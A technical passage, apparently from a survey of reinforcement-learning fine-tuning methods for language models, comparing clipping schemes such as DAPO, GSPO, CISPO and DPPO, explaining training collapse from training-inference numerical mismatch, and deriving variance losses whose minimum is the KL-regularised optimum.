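The divergence can be large even if every ratio stays within the clipping range. Suppose the policy chooses between two equally likely tokens at each position, and an update changes their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so the clip allows the change. The KL divergence from π_old is 0.02 per position, or 20 over 1,000 positions. That is roughly as far as the summarisation policy trained with β = 0.05 moved from π_ref in its entire run. The clip also does not limit the distance from π_ref, because the permitted changes add up over batches.

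Qi and colleagues point out another weakness of clipping. The total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from π_old, so PPO's test of whether |ρ − 1| ≤ ε uses a single token to estimate that distance. If the most probable token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which doesn't trigger the clip with ε = 0.2, although 19% of the probability has moved. The other tokens together have become 20 times as probable, but a sample from π_old is one of them only 1% of the time. Conversely, a token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, which triggers the clip, although almost no probability has moved.

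### Asymmetric clipping

*DAPO* (2025) reports that in early GRPO runs the policy's entropy fell quickly and responses to the same prompt became nearly identical. The paper blames the upper limit. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because its limit would be 1.08. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8:

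min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · A ).

It keeps the lower limit unchanged because a looser one would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same asymmetry.

The new limit lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.0128 in one batch, so the effect has to build up over many batches. If the probability rose exactly to the limit in each batch, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches with the old limit and 16 with the new one. But the new limit also lets the policy move further in a bad direction when a reward is misleading.

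In ByteDance's experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, which made 16 updates per batch, raising the clipping limit increased entropy and raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38. This gain comes from comparing two of ByteDance's own runs and is less than one problem out of 30, although each score averages 32 attempts. ByteDance added its techniques one after another, so the gain might be different in another order. Dynamic sampling, the last technique added, raised the score by eight points.

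In a related experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, Qi and colleagues removed the clipping limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under π_old. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy then collapsed. Removing both worked best, so the upper limit doesn't seem to be the only problem.

### One clipped ratio per response

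Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = ( π(y)/π_old(y) )^(1/|y|).

It then maximises min( s · A, clip(s, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A ), so a clipped response loses its gradient at every token. Averaging over the length makes s vary much less than W, so the clip range is narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004.

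GRPO's token ratio is biased because it omits the ratios of the other tokens in the response. Drawing only one token at each position doesn't cause the bias, since an importance-weighted estimate is unbiased even with one sample, and training averages it over many responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues disagree, arguing that the token ratio can't correct the distribution without averaging over many samples at each position. A later Qwen paper with the same lead author (Zheng, Lin and colleagues) defends the token ratio as a first-order approximation.

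*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* notes that GSPO doesn't restore the exact correction either. When s reaches 1.0004 in a 1,000-token response, W is 1.49, so the exact gradient would give the response 49% more weight, while GSPO gives it 0.04% more. GSPO therefore barely reweights the old samples, and its main effect is to discard responses whose probability has moved too far. The limit on s also allows larger changes in longer responses. In a 10,000-token response, the same s means that W is 55, so a single token could become 50 times as probable without triggering the clip if the others didn't change. *HISPO* (2026) also criticises GSPO for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit.

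The Qwen team compared GSPO with its own tuned version of GRPO on a model derived from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, making four updates per batch. GRPO's clip range was 0.8 to 1.27. With the same training compute, GSPO had higher training rewards and better results on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. The paper shows these results as curves and includes no other method. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only part of the network. GRPO, unlike GSPO, needed an additional technique to keep that part the same between sampling and training.

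GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token gradients are noisy. The difference in clipping is weak evidence for this by itself, because it could arise whichever method learned better. If token log-ratios were independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, GSPO would clip about 15% of 1,000-token responses and GRPO would clip practically no tokens. However, the researchers also report that the difference stayed at the same order of magnitude when they adjusted the clip ranges.

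### Capping the weight

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), which clips a token's weight but never removes its gradient. The gradient for each token is

clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A · ∇log π(y_t|h_t),

and the software treats the clipped ratio as a constant when it differentiates. In MiniMax's experiments only the upper limit had any effect. The weight is then min(ρ, C), where C is the cap, which is truncated importance sampling. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) traces the technique to Ionides (2008) and uses CISPO's update as its truncated baseline.

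MiniMax developed CISPO after finding that GRPO failed to encourage long reasoning in its model. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" often began a new line of reasoning but had low probabilities. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update, so clipping removed them from later updates on the same batch. Qi and colleagues later listed the 50 tokens that GRPO clipped most often in correct answers from Qwen3-4B. The list includes reflective words such as "Wait" and "Instead", but also ordinary tokens such as "the", "1" and "+".

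*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a cap reduces variance but adds bias. For the whole-response ratio W, with 10,000 tokens and s = 0.02, a cap of 3 cuts the variance from 54 to 0.7 but lowers the average from 1 to 0.51. The cap removes about half the total weight, all of it from responses that are more than three times as likely under the current policy as under π_old. Token ratios vary less, so a cap on them removes less weight.

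Keeping every gradient also removes PPO's stopping rule. In the two-answer question, enough PPO updates on one batch raise π(a) from 0.2 to 0.36, where it stops, whereas CISPO updates keep raising it towards 1. With CISPO, the number of updates and the learning rate have to limit how far the policy moves.

MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B with CISPO, GRPO and DAPO on DAPO's mathematics data and tested each version on AIME 2024. CISPO scored higher than the other two after the same number of steps, and matched DAPO in half as many. CISPO also used DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty, so the comparison with DAPO isolates the effect of clipping better than the comparison with GRPO. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) shows that the company kept CISPO for its later models.

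### Testing the divergence instead of the ratio

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps the token ratio as the weight but bases the decision to drop a gradient on a divergence. A token's gradient is

M · ρ · A · ∇log π(y_t|h_t),

where M is 0 if the ratio has moved away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours and the divergence D exceeds a threshold δ. Otherwise M is 1. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary would need a lot of memory, so the simplest version uses |π(y_t|h_t) − π_old(y_t|h_t)|, the change in the sampled token's probability. The table compares this test with PPO's for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.15:

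| Change in probability | Advantage | Ratio | Change in size | PPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | positive | 100 | 0.0099 | drops | keeps |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | negative | 0.1 | 0.009 | drops | keeps |
| 0.50 to 0.62 | positive | 1.24 | 0.12 | drops | keeps |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | negative | 0.81 | 0.19 | keeps | drops |

The last row is Qi and colleagues' example of a dangerous change that PPO misses. With δ set to 0.2, as in four of their five large experiments, this version would also have kept that gradient. A second version, which uses a KL divergence with a threshold of 0.05, would have dropped it. Both thresholds are far looser than the theory requires for a useful guarantee on long responses. The theory therefore supports measuring a divergence but doesn't explain why these thresholds work.

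The simple test can also miss changes among the tokens that the policy didn't sample. Qi and colleagues tried tracking the 20 most probable tokens as well, but found no significant gain.

Qi and colleagues compared the rules on 1,460 MATH problems that the starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, could solve at least sometimes, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO came close, while training with uncapped token ratios and no mask eventually collapsed. Capping the ratios at 3, as in CISPO, made it collapse earlier. They suspect that the cap hurts because it mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens. They stabilised the uncapped version by dropping only those tokens in below-average responses that had fallen in probability by at least 0.5. These tokens made up at most 0.5% of updates.

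In the five larger experiments, on Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit and reached higher final scores. It was also more stable than CISPO, which collapsed in one of them. On open-ended instructions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DPPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 77.1% with GRPO and 59.4% before training. Qi and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves.

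CISPO did best in MiniMax's comparison but badly in the one by Qi and colleagues. The comparisons used different models, caps and numbers of updates per batch, and each team was testing its own proposal, so the results don't give a reliable ranking.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) objects that DPPO's gradient still changes abruptly at the threshold, and that a token beyond it gets no gradient to push it back, which a smooth penalty can provide. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) penalises the variance of the token ratios instead of clipping them. This penalty brings back the problem with rare tokens, because a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 0.98 to the variance at its position while moving only 1% of the probability.

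## When training runs collapse

A training run collapses when a model that had been improving gets worse and doesn't recover. The reward falls, sometimes to near zero, and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) often jumps at about the same time. Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, may fall to zero, making all responses to a prompt nearly identical, or rise until the text is nonsense. Many runs have collapsed despite clipping and importance ratios, and experiments since 2025 have traced several of these failures to rounding errors.

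The warning signs don't always appear together. Microsoft (2026) found that, in training with tools, the largest importance ratios grew without any spike in the average loss, reward or entropy. *RAGEN-2* describes agents whose entropy stays stable while their reasoning turns into boilerplate that doesn't depend on the question. Verma's *What Broke & Why* mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, but that is a different problem because the fault lay in the reward itself.

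### Different probabilities from the same weights

Most training systems generate responses with an inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both engines use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example with four-bit numbers, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down. The errors are much smaller with 16-bit numbers, but a language model does billions of additions for each token.

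The inference engine samples from a policy μ, which can differ from π_old, the training engine's version of the policy with the same weights. In *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that some tokens in their Qwen2.5-32B experiments had probability 1 under μ and 0 under π_old. Training is therefore slightly off-policy even with one update per batch.

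Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, reached the same diagnosis after four GRPO runs failed while training Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools. Training proceeded normally in each run until the gradient norm exploded. This happened both in runs with one update per batch of 1,024 responses and in runs with four, so reusing batches couldn't be the whole explanation.

The cleanest test comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. VeXact shares the training engine's model code and uses batch-invariant kernels, a technique from Thinking Machines Lab. These are small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order however many responses they process at once. Replacing vLLM with VeXact removes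 the mismatch without changing the learning algorithm.

| Experiment | Measure | With vLLM | With VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | Training reward | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 | Reached 0.753 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | Reward on AIME 2024 | Fell from 0.293 to 0.067 | Reached 0.534 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | Training reward | Fell to 0.4 or near zero, depending on the importance ratio | Stayed around 0.93 |

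The GRPO runs with VeXact were stable with all three random seeds. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can make training collapse, at least on mathematics, the only subject tested.

Mismatch doesn't always have this effect. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with a mildly quantised sampler, which stored its numbers at somewhat lower precision. Training stayed stable for 800 steps without correction, whereas the vLLM run in the table began to decline after step 280. The two experiments used different data and baselines, so they don't show how much mismatch is safe.

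### How small errors accumulate

The average difference between the engines is small. In the 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO experiment, most tokens had very similar log-probabilities, but the largest difference within a batch could reach about 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. Marek and Ryabinin argue that training collapses because these errors don't cancel over many batches, as random errors largely would.

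They split the expected update after a given piece of text into two parts. The signal depends on which next tokens lead to better rewards. The other part, which they call drift, is

(average advantage after this text) · E_μ[ ∇log π ],

where the second factor averages over the next token. If μ and π are equal, that factor is zero. Otherwise, drift moves π towards μ after text with a positive average advantage, and away from μ after text with a negative one. It does this even for tokens that have no effect on the reward.

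Suppose that after a promising line of argument the model writes either "So" or "Thus", and the choice doesn't affect the answer. The training engine gives "So" a probability of 0.5. The inference engine's log-odds are always 0.1 higher, so it gives 0.525. If the average advantage is 0.5, the gradient on the log-odds of "So" is 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125. That is about a thirteenth of the reward gradient at the start of the two-answer question. After each update, the inference engine receives the new weights, but its log-odds are again 0.1 higher than π's, so the gap remains. The probability of "So" keeps rising as long as such text leads to above-average rewards.

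Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove the drift, because the advantages then average zero over the group but not after each piece of text. To test the feedback loop, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with slightly perturbed sampler weights. Rewards of 0 and 1 with no baseline gave stable training when the sampler was fixed, but were the least stable of the three reward settings when the sampler received each update. Since the rewards were the same in both cases, this supports their explanation. Group-centred rewards were the most stable with the updated sampler, but this is weaker evidence about drift because a baseline also reduces variance.

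Score centering subtracts E_μ[∇log π] from each token's ∇log π, which removes the drift without using importance ratios. The inference engine only has to record the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens. On models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, score centering matched or beat truncated importance sampling, and its lead grew with heavier quantisation of the sampler.

### Why GRPO's importance ratio doesn't fix it

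Many GRPO implementations use the training engine to recompute π_old for the sampled tokens. The ratio π/π_old then equals 1 at the first update, however large the mismatch between the training and inference engines, so neither the ratio nor the clip corrects for that mismatch. In the VeXact comparison, the reward of the run that recomputed π_old fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to near zero after step 1,665. During the first decline, estimates of the KL divergence between π and π_old stayed close to those of the stable run, so they would not have alerted a developer to the problem.

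The alternative uses the probabilities that the inference engine recorded, which gives the ratio π/μ. This version also failed, although its reward levelled off at about 0.4. The VeXact paper suggests that the optimiser exploits rounding errors in the training engine, so its improvements don't carry over to the inference engine. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The explanation needs further testing because the zero is surprising. Tokens share parameters, so an update for one can lower the probability of another even without rounding errors.

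### Higher precision and other remedies

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame the number format. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of values but spaces them far apart. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, an older format. FP16's range is much narrower, so small gradients can round to zero, but training software can prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large number and dividing the gradients by the same number afterwards.

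They tested both formats on the 1,460 solvable MATH problems that the DPPO experiments later used, making four updates per batch. The GRPO version was Dr. GRPO, and they ran some methods in two training libraries, verl and Oat:

| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% (verl), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed early |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% (verl), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed later |
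| GRPO with whole-response weights, dropping those above 3 | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with whole-response weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The whole-response log-ratio between the engines was about 24 times smaller in FP16. All the algorithms tested in FP16, including GRPO, performed almost equally well. FP16 also prevented collapses in a 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model and in LoRA training, which updates only a small set of added weights. Training rewards were higher with FP16 on Qwen3-14B and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

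More precise arithmetic during generation doesn't explain the gain. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 22.6% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 20.1% in FP16 and 22.3% in 32-bit arithmetic, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. In another test, BF16 training stayed stable when only generation used 32-bit arithmetic, but generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 gave the same stability without the slowdown.

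FP16 reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, as Marek and Ryabinin note. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that its narrow range could cause problems in extremely large models, and that developers may prefer 8-bit formats for speed. Exact agreement between engines is possible but harder to maintain. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* achieved it with the TorchTitan training library, but this required two copies of the model code, and a small change to either can break the match. The first version also couldn't use the compiler that speeds up generation in vLLM.

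Developers can also correct for the mismatch afterwards. In the VeXact experiments, the best correction capped each token's weight π_old/μ and dropped any response whose total mismatch was too large. Training with this correction closely followed the run without mismatch. Developers who don't have such a run for comparison must choose both thresholds by trial and error. Corrections also leave what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. They help the algorithm optimise π, but users receive responses from μ, and the best model weights for π aren't necessarily the best for μ.

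### Expert routing

Rounding errors can cause more harm in a mixture-of-experts model. At each layer, a router chooses a few parts of the network, called experts, to process each token. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change the choice and send the token through different parameters. Weight updates also change the routing. The GSPO paper reports that about 10% of the active experts changed after each update of a 30-billion-parameter model, which made GRPO's token ratios fluctuate.

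Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested several remedies on a model derived from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They used 8-bit arithmetic for generation and BF16 for training to make the mismatch between the two large. Their baseline was a policy gradient with capped token weights, a clip and group-centred rewards. With one update per batch, this baseline was the most stable of the methods they compared and scored highest on competition mathematics. When they removed its correction for the mismatch, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed.

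Routing replay makes the training engine reuse earlier expert choices. One version, R2, reuses the choices the training engine made with the old weights, and the other, R3, reuses those the inference engine made during generation. Both change the policy that the algorithm optimises, because the updated router might otherwise choose different experts.

With one update per batch, R3 reduced the measured mismatch but didn't improve performance, and it didn't prevent collapse when the importance correction was missing. With two or four updates, training collapsed if either replay or clipping was missing. R2 did better than R3 with two updates, but with four and eight R2 eventually became unstable and R3 did better. Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest that fixing the experts introduces a bias that is worth accepting only when the samples are old enough.

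The original R3 paper found a benefit with one update per batch. Zheng, Lin and colleagues point out that its experiments lasted at most 180 steps and used BF16 for generation. Their own runs used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours in total, or five to six GPU-hours per update, but they report no repeats with different random seeds. The evidence for replay with reused batches is therefore good for this model, but R3 could overtake R2 at a different point in another model.

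### Entropy loss

The exact optimum can have low entropy. In the two-answer question, treating each answer as a single response, entropy is 0.50 under the reference policy and 0.002 at the exact optimum for β = 0.1. Low entropy is a problem when the policy becomes nearly deterministic before it has found good answers, because it then stops sampling alternatives.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes entropy fall too early. In its experiments on distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, runs in which entropy fell faster generally had lower test scores. Making more updates per batch, or reusing data, made entropy fall faster, while larger batches and groups had little effect. A higher sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, lowered accuracy early on but led to greater improvement later.

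A common remedy is to add α times the entropy to the objective. He and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on α and on the training data. One reason may be that, with a vocabulary of V tokens, the entropy at each position equals

log V − KL(π‖uniform),

where "uniform" gives every token the same probability. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference policy writes random tokens, and too large an α pulls the model towards nonsense. Verma's search agent lost its entropy by step 30, and in the next two attempts entropy exploded instead.

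He et al. adjusted α during training to keep entropy above a target. Both this and a well-chosen upper clipping limit improved test scores, but entropy still fell faster than with one update per batch. They used one update per batch for their final 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. An earlier 7-billion-parameter model, trained for mathematics with two updates per batch and adaptive α, scored 69.8% on AIME 2024, while the final 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.2%. Although this comparison isn't controlled, it suggests that reusing samples need not lower scores much if entropy stays high.

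He and colleagues also drop groups whose responses all have the same reward, so that the bonus doesn't gain weight relative to the reward. *RAGEN-2* gives a similar explanation for the boilerplate reasoning it reports. When rewards vary little within a group, the reward gradient is weak, and regularisation that doesn't depend on the question outweighs it.

### Stale samples and DeepSeek-V3.2

Asynchronous training uses stale samples, and a single response can contain text from several versions of the model. Marek and Ryabinin note that the problem is worst for coding agents, whose tasks take anywhere from minutes to days.

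Stale samples and rounding errors both make the training data off-policy, but they respond to different remedies. Staleness fades if updates get smaller as training settles, because old and new versions of the policy become more alike. Rounding errors remain because they occur even when the weights are identical. PPO's clip can restrain changes in the weights, but according to the VeXact paper, Marek and Ryabinin found that corrections such as clipping work against staleness and fail against numerical mismatch. In their own staleness experiments, score centering combined with importance sampling beat importance sampling alone. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can also help.

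DeepSeek-V3.2 deals with both problems. Besides weighting k3 by the importance ratio, DeepSeek made three changes to GRPO. The first drops a response if its advantage is negative and the average of log(μ/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. If that average is 0.05 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, the answer is e⁵⁰ times less probable than when the inference engine wrote it, so the current policy would almost never produce it. Penalising it further would be useless and could disturb other responses through the shared parameters. DeepSeek keeps right answers however old they are. Liu, Li and colleagues say that DeepSeek adopted the measure from their work. The Swift training library offers the same rule, but it is off by default.

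The second change reuses the inference engine's expert choices, as R3 does. In the third, DeepSeek restricts the training engine to the tokens that top-p sampling can draw, which are only the most probable ones. Suppose these tokens have a total probability of 0.9 and one of them has 0.45. The inference engine samples that token with probability 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Without this restriction, the training engine would still give it 0.45, so its ratio would be 0.9 before any update.

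DeepSeek describes the routing change as crucial and says that dropping old wrong answers helped in some unstable settings. It also reports that responses kept to a consistent language with the top-p change. It publishes no ablations showing how much each change contributed. The Qwen experiments support routing replay when batches are reused, but there is less public evidence for the other two changes.

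### Bias, variance and numerical error

Numerical error is the best-supported trigger of collapse, because replacing BF16 with FP16 or vLLM with VeXact makes unstable runs stable and changes little else. It seems to harm training mainly through bias. Li and Liu (2025) distinguish bias, which pushes the optimiser towards the wrong solution, from variance, which makes training stall. This fits the BF16 results, where GRPO with token weights learned quickly and then collapsed, while GRPO with whole-response weights, which had less bias but more variance, learned slowly and didn't collapse.

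However, a biased gradient doesn't always cause a collapse. Dividing by response length lowered scores in Zheng, Lin and colleagues' experiments, but training stayed stable. Training was also stable with k3 in the loss, but not in the reward. In the harmful cases, the error seems to reinforce itself. Drift pulls the policy towards a target that moves with it, and k3 in the reward keeps making rare tokens rarer. Dividing by length has no comparable feedback in these runs.

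Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Precision* that mismatch depends on the course of training, not just on number formats, and that a suitable learning-rate schedule can control it. A 2026 paper, also called *Beyond Precision*, reports that the mismatch's size depends on the model's current weights and that smaller updates suppress it. Qi and colleagues likewise saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. The number-format and learning-rate accounts can both be right if a collapse requires both a mismatch and large updates, because removing either would then prevent it. The VeXact experiments show that gradient noise alone didn't cause the collapses with vLLM, but a lower learning rate might also have prevented them.

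Some collapses may have little to do with rounding. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1*, studied models that learn to use a search engine. They attribute collapse to "lazy likelihood displacement", in which the probability of right answers stagnates or falls along with that of wrong ones. Because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all answers, this could happen even with exact arithmetic. Running the same task with a zero-mismatch inference engine would help separate this cause from rounding.

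These experiments don't directly compare FP16, exact kernels, score centering and a lower learning rate on the same task. Most use mathematics, and the largest model has 32 billion parameters. Qi, Zheng, Marek and their colleagues also optimise objectives without a KL penalty, so their results concern the stability of maximising expected reward. A penalty would pull the policy back as it drifts from π_ref, which might prevent some collapses, but it would also hide the mismatch from a developer who watches only the reward.

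## Losses whose minimum is the exact optimum

A policy gradient is an average over the current policy's own responses, so samples from another policy need importance ratios. The exact optimum π* has a property that holds for each response separately. Several methods turn this property into a squared loss, which has its minimum at π* even when the samples come from another policy.

### The constant regularised reward

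Call the reward minus the penalty on a single response its regularised reward:

R_π(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ).

At the exact optimum, as the formula for π* implies, this equals β log Z for every response. The converse also holds. If R_π(y) equals some constant c for every response, then π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − c)/β). Probabilities must add up to 1, so c has to be β log Z and π has to be π*. To test whether a policy is the exact optimum, it is therefore enough to compare regularised rewards. In the two-answer question with β = 1:

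| Policy | π(a) | R(a) | R(b) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact optimum | 0.405 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0 |
| GRPO, large groups | 0.670 | −0.209 | 0.886 | −1.09 |

At the policy GRPO settles on, the penalty on the right answer is 1.21, which is more than its reward.

### The variance loss

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* introduces AGRO (Any-Generation Reward Optimization), which minimises

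L(π) = ½ Var_μ( R_π(y) ),

where μ is the policy that generated the responses. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if R_π is the same for every response that μ can produce. If μ can produce everything π_ref can, *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* proves that π* is the only minimum.

In the two-answer question, the loss is ½q(1 − q)Δ², where q is μ(a) and Δ is the difference in the table's last column. The sampling policy changes how steep the loss is, but the minimum stays at 0.405 for any q between 0 and 1.

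With the samples held fixed, the gradient is

∇L = −β · E_μ[ ( R_π(y) − E_μ[R_π] ) · ∇log π(y) ].

Gradient descent on the variance loss L therefore resembles RLOO with the KL penalty inside the reward, except that it has no importance ratio and computes the penalty's log-ratio with the current policy instead of π_old, so the penalty grows as the policy moves during repeated updates on one batch. With β = 1 and a batch sampled from the reference policy, PPO without a clip would take π(a) to 1, whereas the variance loss would take it only to 0.405.

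Simply adding the correct KL gradient to a reward gradient from old samples doesn't work. If all the samples come from π_ref, that combination settles at π(a) = 0.338 for β = 1. At β = 0.1 the penalty is never strong enough to stop it, and π(a) goes to 1. AGRO's authors saw the same failure to reach π* in a small test problem. To see what the right penalty is, expand the variance:

L = constant − β · Cov_μ( r, log(π/π_ref) ) + ½β² · Var_μ( log(π/π_ref) ).

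The last term is the appropriate penalty for samples drawn from an older policy. Its gradient matches that of the reverse KL only when the samples come from the current policy, as is also true of k2 in the loss.

### The gradient on fresh samples

When μ is the current policy, ∇L equals −β∇J, so descending the variance loss follows the exact gradient, scaled by β. In the two-answer question, the update divided by β is q(1 − q)Δ, and the exact gradient is p(1 − p)Δ. Old samples therefore change the size of the step but not its direction, although this doesn't hold with more than two answers.

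This result treats the samples as fixed. If the algorithm also differentiates the sampling, as the on-policy version of AGRO does, the gradient gains the term

½ · E_π[ ( R_π(y) − E_π[R_π] )² · ∇log π(y) ].

π* is still the only policy with zero loss among those that keep every response possible. But the variance of a 0/1 reward also shrinks as a policy becomes always wrong, so descent can approach zero loss from the wrong side. In the two-answer question at β = 0.1, the extra term contributes 0.048 to the gradient at the start, against −0.016 from the original term. The update then makes the right answer less probable.

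On-policy AGRO nevertheless did best in the experiments. With Llama 3 8B on MATH, four responses per prompt and β = 0.001, it improved accuracy by about 7% over the reference model, compared with about 4% for both the fixed-sample version and RLOO with a KL penalty. Each result averages two seeds. At such a small β, the extra term dominates early in training, and in our calculation it raises success rates above 50% and lowers those below. The gain may therefore come from making the model more consistent on questions it usually answers correctly, but the experiment doesn't test this.

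### Handling the unknown constant

The constant β log Z is unknown and differs between prompts. The simplest solution is to replace it with the group's mean regularised reward, as AGRO does. *GVPO* (Group Variance Policy Optimization, 2025) does the same and changes only a few lines of GRPO's loss code. The weights on the responses in a group sum to zero, so any constant shared by the group cancels.

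Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, start from trajectory balance, a loss that researchers developed for generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. For a language model it is

( log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β )².

This loss is the squared gap between R_π(y) and β log Z, divided by β². The original method learns Z, while TBA estimates log Z with a group average, which gives the variance loss again.

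With a group mean, the loss is zero at π* for every group, even a group of two. Small groups add noise during training but don't change the optimum, and the noise disappears once the policy reaches π*.

Comparing responses in pairs also removes the constant. REBEL (2024), whose name comes from regressing relative rewards, minimises

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β[ log(π(y₁)/π_old(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_old(y₂)) ] )².

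The variance of a group is half the average squared difference over all its pairs, so this loss is the same as the group-mean loss, apart from the choice of reference.

A third option is to train a network V(x) to predict the constant. Minimising the squared gap between R_π(y) and V(x) over both the policy and V leads to π* and V = β log Z. Unlike a group mean, this works with one response per prompt, but it requires training a second network, like PPO's critic. Errors in V bias the gradient when the samples come from an older policy.

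Kimi k1.5, a model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, shows how much the constant matters. Its update uses the group's mean reward, without the log-ratios, in place of β log Z. Suppose the algorithm trains to convergence on a large batch from the reference policy:

| Constant | π(a) at β = 1 | π(a) at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| β log Z, or the mean regularised reward | 0.405 | 0.9998 |
| Mean reward | 0.383 | 0.908 |

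The error matters less in practice because Kimi k1.5 measures the log-ratio against π_old and updates π_old at each iteration. The wrong constant then mainly affects how far the policy moves in each iteration.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAPL, which instead estimates β log Z from the rewards, as β times the logarithm of the group's average exp(r/β). The estimate approaches the true constant as the group grows, but it can be far off in small groups. At β = 0.1, the true constant in the two-answer question is 0.839. A group of eight with one right answer gives 0.792, while a group with none gives 0. When there are no right answers, leaving the wrong answers at their old probabilities minimises the loss on that group, although the optimum makes them about 4,400 times less likely. At a success rate of 0.2, 17% of groups of eight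 have no right answers.

### The choice of reference

*GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that GVPO's unique minimum is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. But its algorithm replaces the reference policy with the latest policy before each step, so the proof applies to one step at a time. If every step reaches its minimum, n steps give the exact optimum for a penalty of β/n. With β = 1, π(a) goes from 0.2 to 0.405, then 0.649, then 0.834, and approaches 1 with further steps.

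OAPL also penalises distance from the sampling policy, and Ritter and colleagues say they don't consider a penalty for moving away from the original model. Over a whole run, these methods maximise expected reward and use the KL term to limit how far the policy moves in each round, much as PPO uses its clip. AGRO and TBA keep π_ref fixed in their derivations, so their target is the exact optimum.

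If the algorithm resets the reference to the current policy before each update, the log-ratio between them is zero. The gradient is then proportional to the reward minus the group's mean reward, times ∇log π, with no importance ratio even for old samples. *Trinity-RFT* (2025), a paper on a reinforcement learning framework, derives an update of this kind and reports that it worked in exploratory experiments.

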